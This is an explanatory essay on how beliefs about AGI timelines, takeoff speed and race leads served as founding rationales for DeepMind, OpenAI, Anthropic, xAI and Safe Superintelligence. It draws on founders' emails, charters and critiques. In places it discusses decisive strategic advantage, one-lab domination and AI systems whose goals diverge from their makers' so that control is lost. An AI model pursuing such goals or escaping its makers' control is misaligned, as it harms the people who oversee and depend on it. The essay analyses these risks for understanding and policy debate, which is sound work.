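# Takeoff and race beliefs as founding rationales of frontier AI labs

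## How beliefs about speed and lead can justify founding an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models of their time. Several were founded on the expectation that machines would match people at most intellectual work, that progress would then speed up, and that it would matter a great deal which organisation got there first. Their founders chose to build the technology even though they thought it could go catastrophically wrong.

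Demis Hassabis and others founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. According to its own chronology, OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the blogger Dubach. By July 2023, Musk was racing Altman with a new company, xAI, as Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune.

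### Timelines, takeoff and lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets a somewhat higher bar, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI arrives, and people with short timelines expect it soon. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reflects short timelines, since the company thought AI might equal or pass human performance at most intellectual tasks within ten years.

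Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People now call a takeoff slow if it lasts years and fast or "hard" if it lasts months or less, but older texts may use these terms differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, used "slow" for decades or centuries and "fast" for minutes to days, according to the research group AI Impacts. He would have described much of what people now call slow as moderate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a takeoff that is slow by this test would be a drastic change.

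Timelines and takeoff are separate matters. AGI could come soon and then improve gradually, or come late and improve all at once. (OpenAI's leaders have argued that the two are nonetheless connected, by way of a "compute overhang", a stock of existing computing power that a new method could put to use at once.)

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Anthropic already saw the beginnings of this in 2023, in coding models that made its researchers more productive and in a training method that relied less on human feedback. OpenAI thought that even a transition that began slowly would probably be fast in its final stages. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave the main reason to expect a smoother takeoff. A slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI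 itself, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives.

A lead is the calendar time the next developer needs to match the first. If a rival can do in June what a lab could do in March, the lab's lead is three months. The lab spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work instead of making its AI more capable.

### The argument in five premises

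Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the 2026 document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, admit that a company which fears AI and builds it is in a peculiar position. They call it a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Spelled out, and put as a founder might put it, the bet has five premises:

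1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Being at the frontier lets us turn that care into safety.
5. Our entry does less harm by speeding the race than it does good.

If all five hold, founding the lab looks like a duty rather than a temptation.

The first two premises appear almost word for word in an email that Altman, then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk in May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it from court records. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A decade later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still called the coming transition "inevitable".

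The first premise concerns only whether AGI arrives, so a founder can be right about it and still bring the date forward by several years. The claim that AGI "will happen anyway" therefore does nothing to establish the fifth premise, though it can make the harm of joining in feel close to zero.

The second premise conflates two fears, one about power and the other about accidents. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the company existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create. The fear about accidents is that a careless developer will build a system whose goals diverge from its makers' and lose control of it. OpenAI named both dangers in 2023, but they call for different remedies. Someone afraid of a dictatorship can welcome several equally strong labs, because each checks the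 others, whereas someone afraid of an accident should count every additional lab as another chance of one, unless the newcomer makes the others safer.

The third premise is that the lab will be more careful than whoever would otherwise have held its place. A new company has only its intentions to offer as evidence, and even insiders may doubt them. In the same 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman, who had been working with Musk and Altman for less than two years, told Musk that the structure under negotiation could give him absolute control over AGI, and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment.

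Anthropic gives the fullest defence of the fourth premise. It holds that many of the most serious safety problems may show up only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. It also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff, customers and reputation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that today's engineers lack the understanding to change this. If they are right, it makes no difference how careful the leading lab is, because no frontier lab knows how to make its systems safe.

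The last premise requires weighing quantities that nobody could measure when these labs began. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that this was a balancing act. It wanted to avoid safety-motivated research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also thought too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind.

A founder who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. With stakes this large, that might still be worth a bet, but if the fifth premise is false, the lab has made things worse by existing. The premises are also not really independent, because three of them depend on how fast takeoff goes and how large the lead is.

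### How takeoff and lead change the argument

The table takes the case most favourable to the founder, in which the careful lab is itself the one in front.

| Takeoff and lead | Who is first matters (premise 2) | Frontier position turns care into safety (premise 4) | Entry does more good than harm (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, large lead | Strongest: the leader may outrun everyone | Stronger: the leader can afford to stop, though it has little time to learn | Stronger, but only if the lab does spend its lead |
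| Fast, small lead | Strong, though the winner is hard to predict | Weaker: almost any pause gives the lead away | Weakest: pressure peaks when there is least time to correct mistakes |
| Slow, large lead | Moderate: rivals have years to catch up | Strongest: time to study, repair and share what works | Stronger: little pressure from behind |
| Slow, small lead | Weakest: several labs arrive together | Mixed: plenty of time, but one lab controls little | Mixed: one more lab adds little harm and little good |

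The second column depends on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological and general superiority large enough for complete world domination. In the online reading group on Bostrom's book that KatjaGrace (2014) introduced in *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano estimated how hard this would be for a company to achieve. He reasoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive, and would have a modest fraction of world output at ten thousand times. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise argues that if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027,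 progress would come mainly from software, capabilities would jump, and the risk that one lab or government gains a decisive advantage would rise.

The fourth premise depends on how much lead a company can realistically expect. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much time they leave for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and determined action by the US government one to three. A leading company without either would have two to nine months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives such a company one to twelve months before a competitor overtakes it, and the plan it describes does not promise a high degree of safety, because the resources are too small. So the rows with a small lead, which are less favourable, probably matter most for a private lab.

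The table also favors the newcomer by putting it in front. A new lab usually starts behind, and when it catches up, it shortens another lab's lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead will matter for safety and that a tight race carries the greatest risks. He was writing about the United States and China, but the point also applies to companies, where it puts two founding aims in conflict. Entering the race to stop one company from winning makes leads smaller, but a lab that hopes to slow down near the end and do safety work needs a large lead. Researchers have studied much the same conflict using formal models of AI races, in which a competitor can trade safety for speed.

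### A three-month lead

People who expect a fast takeoff care so much about small leads because the same lead in time represents more progress when research is faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At ordinary research speed, its lead is worth three months of progress. If AI makes research ten times faster at both companies, and the rival still reaches each milestone three months after the leader, the lead is worth thirty months of progress at the ordinary speed.

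The leader then stops capability work for two months to work on safety, while the rival carries on. One month of lead remains, equal to ten months of progress at the former pace. If AI also speeds up safety research tenfold, the pause yields twenty months' worth of it. That assumption is optimistic, since some safety work consists of waiting to see how a system behaves in use. On these numbers, a short pause looks well worthwhile. But each week of delay now gives up ten weeks of progress at the former pace, and a lab that had overestimated its lead by a month would have none left after the pause.

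All of this assumes that the lead stays at three months of calendar time as research accelerates, but it may not. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could give one project a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff. He reasoned that a thirty-year technological lead was plausibly enough during the Industrial Revolution, so if takeoff were ten to a hundred times faster, a proportionally shorter lead would be enough. He retracted a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in calendar time with a lead in ideas.

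He compares the labs to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of two labs that keep all their discoveries secret, and of the labs in the example above. Suppose instead that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries open to everyone. Most of the acceleration is then shared, like a wind pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks greatly. In the extreme case, where all of the acceleration is shared, the leader keeps only its original lead of three months' worth of ideas, and a rival working ten times faster covers that distance in about nine days. The two-month pause now leaves the careful lab about seven weeks behind.

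Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain it. A lab that plans to use its lead for safety work therefore needs a lead based on things its rivals cannot get, such as unpublished methods. Anthropic generally did not publish its capability research, though its reason was to avoid speeding up the field.

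### Caution or haste

How people respond to the alarming prospect of thirty months of progress in three depends on which of the two fears in the second premise they find worse. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder who later joined Anthropic, described two responses to the same forecast in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century*. In his "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing AI that automates science in a rushed or reckless way, and the remedy is coordination, possibly worldwide, to reduce the pressure to rush. In the "competition" frame, the focus is on which governments and companies develop it. Karnofsky worried that people who heard the forecast would settle on the competition frame because it is easier to grasp. In a later Cold Takes piece, he described a listener who concludes that the right people must be first and sets out to help build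 powerful AI as fast as possible.

A founder can reply that the situation forces a careful person to hurry. Whether it does depends partly on what the other labs want. If they would all rather slow down and are racing only because they fear one another, an agreement would let them slow down, and one more careful lab might help bring it about. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected that view of the industry. If some developers are racing because they want to, a careful lab that joins the race cannot count on them to stop when it does.

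OpenAI has favored speed first and caution later. In 2023 it wanted to build and release successively stronger systems, but also thought that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it again raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach recursive self-improvement. This plan is coherent, but it calls for caution when research is moving fastest and when, by the numbers above, a lab that stops alone may have nine days before its rival overtakes it.

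## Preventing a single winner: the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

### DeepMind's single careful project

In August 2010, Demis Hassabis announced at a San Francisco conference that he wanted to build AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that he stalled just before he said the word. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his book *The Infinity Machine*, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the investor Peter Thiel got half of DeepMind for $2 million. Hassabis had no alternative, because nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

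The field was small enough that one group could imagine building safe AI alone. Mallaby writes in his biography that Hassabis thought a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI, in a passage quoted by *Book review*, a LessWrong essay. Bostrom uses the term for a world in which one body makes the highest-level decisions and nobody can challenge it. Hassabis pictured a team of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence, much as physicists had worked on the atomic bomb in New Mexico. In 2022, he said on DeepMind's podcast that he had always imagined pausing the push for better performance as AGI came close, so that the world's best minds could examine the systems in detail.

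The pause depends on there being a single project, because only a lab with no rivals can take as long as it likes over safety without being overtaken. But a single project lasts only as long as everyone capable of starting another either joins it or stays away, and it is unclear how Hassabis meant to bring that about. According to Mallaby, the idea came up in conversation periodically, which makes it sound more like a hope than a worked-out strategy. Hassabis made his remark about pausing twelve years after the founding, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed in 2010 than a document from that year would be.

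DeepMind soon needed more money and computing power than Thiel would provide. Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg seemed to think AI was no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. In early 2014 he sold the company to Google for £400 million.

DeepMind's founders wanted protection from Google once it owned the company. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that Hassabis also obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for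 military purposes.

Under these terms, DeepMind would use Google's computers to work towards AGI, and Google would lose control of the AGI once it was built. The terms were ambitious, given that Google was paying for everything, and not all of them have held. Google later dropped the military pledge and now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis also made lengthy attempts to separate DeepMind from Google, but they failed. Mallaby devotes a chapter to them.

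### Altman's proposal to Musk

Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind too. According to Mallaby, Musk once told Hassabis that a settlement on Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow the settlers. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI as well. Hassabis rejected his bid, pointing out that Musk had no serious computing power.

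On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that someone other than Google should build it first. He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator and thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and staff would earn start-up-like rewards if the project worked. Altman and Hassabis both took the Manhattan Project as their model, each with his own organisation in charge.

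Altman gave more detail on 24 June, in a message reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from the founders' later lawsuit. He wanted to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. A foundation would own the technology, and he suggested five people to govern it, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. They would use it for the good of the world, and would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

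This was a plan to win first and distribute power afterwards. In the interim, five people would hold the power that Altman did not want Google to have. As a safeguard, he proposed that the researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built, and by November he was also planning bylaws that required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But these safeguards depended on the judgement of the people in charge, so the plan relied heavily on the founder's third premise, that his group would be more careful than the alternative.

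The founders wanted a gentler tone in public. Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook was spending. On the day of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and he asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

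Hassabis was angry for a personal reason. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and in Mallaby's account they then used what they had heard to double-cross him. Mallaby writes that the founding of OpenAI was "the Fall" to those who believed in a singleton.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

OpenAI aimed to prevent concentrated power by spreading the technology. In his draft of its opening statement, Altman wrote of "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible". Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued in the essay "Should AI Be Open?" that spreading the technology could be dangerous.

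Alexander worried that if everyone had the latest methods, the least careful developer would finish first, because it would skip the work of figuring out how to control its system. He granted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, since it would stop anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. But he thought it more likely that AI would go from below human level to far above it very quickly.

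A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that last belief. Suppose published methods let a careless team build human-level AI in nine months, while a careful team needs twelve. If takeoff lasts two months, publication has helped the careless team build an uncontrolled superintelligence a month before the careful team reaches human level. If takeoff lasts ten years, the careless team's system is still not far beyond human level when the careful team finishes three months later. Other groups also have the published methods, and they have years to notice what has gone wrong and build defences, so publication mostly helps the defenders.

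The argument also depends on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. If both took equally long, a careless team would have no head start for openness to make worse.

Hassabis sent Alexander's essay to Musk on 2 January 2016, in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints with Hassabis's name on it. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for the safety problem and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world", and he asked for counter-arguments. Hassabis had a motive to discourage a competitor, but that doesn't affect whether Alexander was right.

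Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied the same day, restating its argument. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term and perhaps the medium term, because it helped recruitment, and Musk answered his email with "Yup".

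Sutskever's policy guards against careless developers but weakens the safeguard against a single winner. While OpenAI publishes its methods, others can keep up with it, which limits its power. Once it stops publishing its latest and most valuable discoveries, everyone else has to trust its promise to share the benefits. Sutskever may have been right to make that trade if he expected a hard takeoff.

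A hard takeoff may come with little warning, so a lab that waits for clear signs of danger before it stops sharing its research may already have published most of what a careless rival needs.

OpenAI was willing to say that its openness might end. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that doing so was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He gave benefiting the world as the reason for publishing now and left out recruitment.

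### Who would control OpenAI

Fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI's launch. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a race that everyone thinks is dangerous, a competitor who overestimates its rivals moves faster than the facts require and gives them more reason for alarm, though the same habit may be sound in ordinary business.

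By July 2017, nineteen months after its launch, OpenAI was planning to get far ahead of its competitors, although it had promised to keep AI's power from being concentrated in a few hands. In an email from that month, which OpenAI has published, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". This assumed that somebody had found the right algorithm, which he thought would take two to four more years of experiments. He wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". One way to do so was to get exclusive access to a promising new chip from the start-up Cerebras.

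Hardware on that scale required investors, so the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the equity, the role of chief executive and, at least at first, unequivocal control. Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they sent the email about an "AGI dictatorship", arguing that it made no sense to fear that Hassabis would create one and then build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

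Musk had argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's greatest power over him was their freedom to leave. In their email, they disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because the question had seemed arrogant. They said they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk called the email "the final straw" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

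OpenAI released the exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had a strong reason to pick messages that made him look hungry for control. But the court copy reprinted by Internal Tech Emails has the same text, including the two founders' criticisms of themselves and their doubts about Altman. The exchange is good evidence that in 2017 they were worried about power in anyone's hands, not only Google's. It also shows that they were late to apply this worry to their own organisation, since they had been ready to sign the day before.

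In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI should expand massively, but also put more effort into safety and say publicly that it would not destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote. Musk resigned as co-chair in February.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its Charter two months later, in April 2018 (Willison 2026). The Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case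 agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

On its face, this is a remarkable promise, because the company making it accepts that someone else might win. Keeping it would partly achieve Hassabis's idea of pooling the field's talent in a single team near the end. It would also combine two competitors into one project with a longer lead over everyone else, and that project could use the lead to work on safety.

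However, OpenAI kept a good deal of discretion. It decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company founded out of distrust of its rivals may never be satisfied that one is. The two-year trigger is only an example of a possible condition. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it says policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If OpenAI does stay there, a rival is less likely to come close to AGI first.

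The clause works best when one project is clearly ahead. To apply it, OpenAI would have to know how likely a rival was to succeed within two years, even though the rival's most important results might be secret, and that the rival was closer than OpenAI. Suppose three labs each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. All three pass the suggested threshold, so it doesn't determine which one the others should help. If each also thinks it is slightly ahead, as competitors often do, all three could sign the same promise in good faith and none would stop to help another.

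Takeoff speed also matters here. Two years is enough time to negotiate an agreement, move staff and settle who controls the result. But if a private breakthrough could take a lab from an uncertain position to superintelligence in a few months, its chance of success might stay below one half until it was too late to make those arrangements.

OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment became uncertain when the company restructured. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign concerned with the restructuring, compares the safeguards under several arrangements. The commitment survives in some and disappears by default in another, which suggests that its legal force depends heavily on the body that holds OpenAI to the Charter.

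In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles and did not repeat the Charter's commitment. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the commitment unchanged.

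The new sentence is better suited to a field with several leaders, because nobody has to identify which one is ahead. It could even lead all of them to pause. But it is a prediction about what OpenAI will need to do, with no suggested threshold and no commitment to stop competing with anyone. In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the old clause there or explain why the new list lacked it.

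### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI, and announced it that July. Fortune noted in a headline that he had once compared work on AI to "summoning the demon". His reason for starting the company was close to the one Altman gave in 2015. Musk said he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, xAI would try to build it well. He had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and it was now one of the companies he wanted to counterbalance.

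In 2015 Musk was worried about who would hold the power, but in 2023 he argued that the safest AI would be one that was as curious as possible about the universe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. That is a conjecture about how an AI would behave, and it offers no protection against the AI's owner. Musk has since merged xAI into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, which *Book review* describes as strange given how often he expressed fear of a big corporation controlling AI.

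Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. A report by Vance that year, listed in the bibliography *‘AI safety’ tag*, presents the company as a continuation of Sutskever's work. The company's founding announcement promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said that the company would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It would release nothing before that product, to keep commercial pressure from distorting the work.

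Sutskever's plan for Safe Superintelligence is closer to Hassabis's secluded research centre than to the OpenAI of 2015. Sutskever kept the idea from his 2016 email that a lab may share the benefits of AI without sharing the science, but dropped OpenAI's early openness. His plan also departs from OpenAI's later strategy of releasing increasingly powerful systems so that society can adapt. Hassabis imagined his centre as the only one, but Safe Superintelligence had to promise speed because other labs already existed.

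### Another racer each time

Mallaby calls OpenAI "the first rival", and xAI and Safe Superintelligence followed. Each founder had a reason not to leave the outcome to the existing laboratories, and each created another laboratory that the next founder could fear. The objection is that, however much these entrants sped up the whole field, they at least made it harder for any one developer to slow down.

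The founders' reply is that having several developers prevents any one of them from gaining too much power. Brockman told Wired that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". He and Altman still used a version of this argument on 30 November 2026, when they wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". On this view, adding a competitor was the founders' aim, and the real danger would have been a single project under Hassabis, however careful.

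Altman has sometimes made a similar-sounding argument for broad access to AI rather than competition between developers. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that his new principles offered widespread access to AI as the alternative to concentrated power and did not mention competing providers. Access is a much weaker check than competition. A company whose system is used by a billion people can still change it, restrict it or keep a better version for itself, but it can't as easily overrule a second company of similar strength.

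Even the stronger argument depends on Brockman's condition that the agents have about the same capabilities. If takeoff is fast enough to make a small lead decisive, adding competitors changes who is likely to win but does not prevent a single winner. Sutskever's wish for an overwhelming hardware advantage suggests that OpenAI did not always want rivals to match its capabilities.

Mallaby doubts that anyone will win outright. Even if AI began to improve itself very quickly, he argues, its owner would still need a long time to build data centres, find electricity for them and fit the systems into the work of one organisation after another. If he is right, several laboratories can coexist, and the founders' reply becomes more plausible. But Google would also have been less likely to dominate the world by arriving first, which weakens the original reason for founding OpenAI.

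The founders would be right in a middle case, where takeoff is slow enough for a second laboratory to keep up but a laboratory without competitors for a decade could still entrench itself. OpenAI's founders could reasonably have feared this in 2015, when DeepMind was well ahead. But Google would probably have faced a competitor before long even without OpenAI. Facebook had offered more for DeepMind than Google had, and Musk named Facebook alongside Google when he discussed how much money OpenAI had to promise.

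None of this answers the fear of accidents. Mallaby remarks that the world is no safer if one or two laboratories are safe and the other eight are not, and concludes that governments have to enforce standards on all of them. Hassabis's plan was the better one for preventing accidents, provided that it could have lasted. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. *Book review* is unconvinced, pointing out that countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now, and that Musk and Altman seem to have started the race for reasons unrelated to China. Still, DeepMind could not stop even the guests at its own safety board meeting from backing a competitor, and it had no way to stop anyone else from doing so.

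## Building AGI early to keep the takeoff slow: OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first. In February 2023, about three months after releasing ChatGPT, the company published a different reason for hurrying, one that would apply even to a lab with no rivals. It argued that building AGI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower, and that a slower takeoff would be safer.

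### The safest quadrant

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman compared four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs, and wrote that "many of us" thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. He argued that short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and would probably leave less of a compute overhang, which would make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

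He was more definite in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, he called short timelines with a slow takeoff the most likely good world and said that "we optimized the company to have maximum impact in that world". He was very afraid of fast takeoffs, and thought a slow one would be hard to get if timelines were long. Altman also said that OpenAI was trying to push for that kind of world, so he meant helping to bring it about as well as preparing for it.

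He explained the point about coordination only in passing, in a footnote listing "gifts" that OpenAI had not expected when it began. One was that AGI seemed to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was working on it. A few visible developers should find it easier to agree on a slowdown than many hidden ones.

In the statement, OpenAI also argues for gradual deployment, which people often confuse with the argument for speed. OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". It argued that if it released a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, users would discover the faults while the stakes were low, and governments would have time to write rules. Its researchers would benefit too, because their best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Altman added that OpenAI would significantly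 change its plans if releases began to arm malicious actors or accelerate an unsafe race.

Someone can accept all of this and still want AGI to come late, with long gaps between releases. Only the overhang and coordination arguments support building it early.

### How a compute overhang forms

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, whatever AI researchers do. A lab discovers how to build AGI today, and its budget pays for enough chips to run 1,000 copies. The same budget will run 2,000 copies in two years, 4,000 in four and 32,000 in ten. The AI workforce therefore grows by about 41% a year, and people have a decade to adapt as it grows.

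Now suppose nobody discovers the method until the tenth year. Chips have improved by then, so the same budget buys 32 times as much computing power, and the lab can run 32,000 copies on the first day. The overhang is the computing power that accumulated while the method was missing. If the copies can do AI research, 32,000 new researchers start work at once, possibly before anyone outside the lab has heard of them.

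But the early lab can always run at least as many copies as the late one. In year ten both can run 32,000, and the early lab has also had ten years of improvements. So building early makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, although society then encounters it in stages. How much that helps depends on what people do between stages.

The size of the overhang depends on the length of the delay and how fast hardware improves. A reader commenting on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. If computing power per dollar instead doubles every two and a half years, an estimate the researcher Tom Davidson cites in his work on takeoff, it rises by a factor of only about 2.3 in three years and 16 in ten. At that rate, a short pause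 would leave a modest overhang unless budgets also jumped.

### Hardware, ideas and the pace of the rebound

Delay does not create an overhang by itself. In the discussion under *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a commenter imagined humanity hibernating for twenty years and then resuming where it left off, in which case takeoff would be just as fast as without the pause. The commenter also imagined a century of technical and economic progress happening overnight, so that AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. Delay therefore speeds up takeoff only if something useful to AI accumulates in the meantime, and building AGI early slows takeoff only if AI is still held back afterwards by something scarce.

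Most people who make the argument see chips as the scarce resource. The argument therefore assumes that hardware improves at about the same rate whether or not anyone is building frontier AI. If demand from AI labs pays for new chip factories, a lab that builds early also increases the number of chips available when a later breakthrough comes. A lab that took the argument seriously would not want chips to become plentiful sooner, as critics quickly pointed out when Altman set out to raise money to make more of them.

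The missing ingredient also has to be an idea, because only an idea could come ten years late and immediately make use of the hardware built in the meantime. But ideas in AI seem to come largely from experiments on big computers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its forecast on the same assumption, treating computing power for experiments as the input that produces better algorithms. In its illustrative scenario, slower growth in computing power means that AI can do month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 rather than 2029. If this is right, methods and hardware tend to advance together, and a method is unlikely to appear a decade after the hardware could support it. Slowing the growth of computing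 power would then be another way to avoid an overhang.

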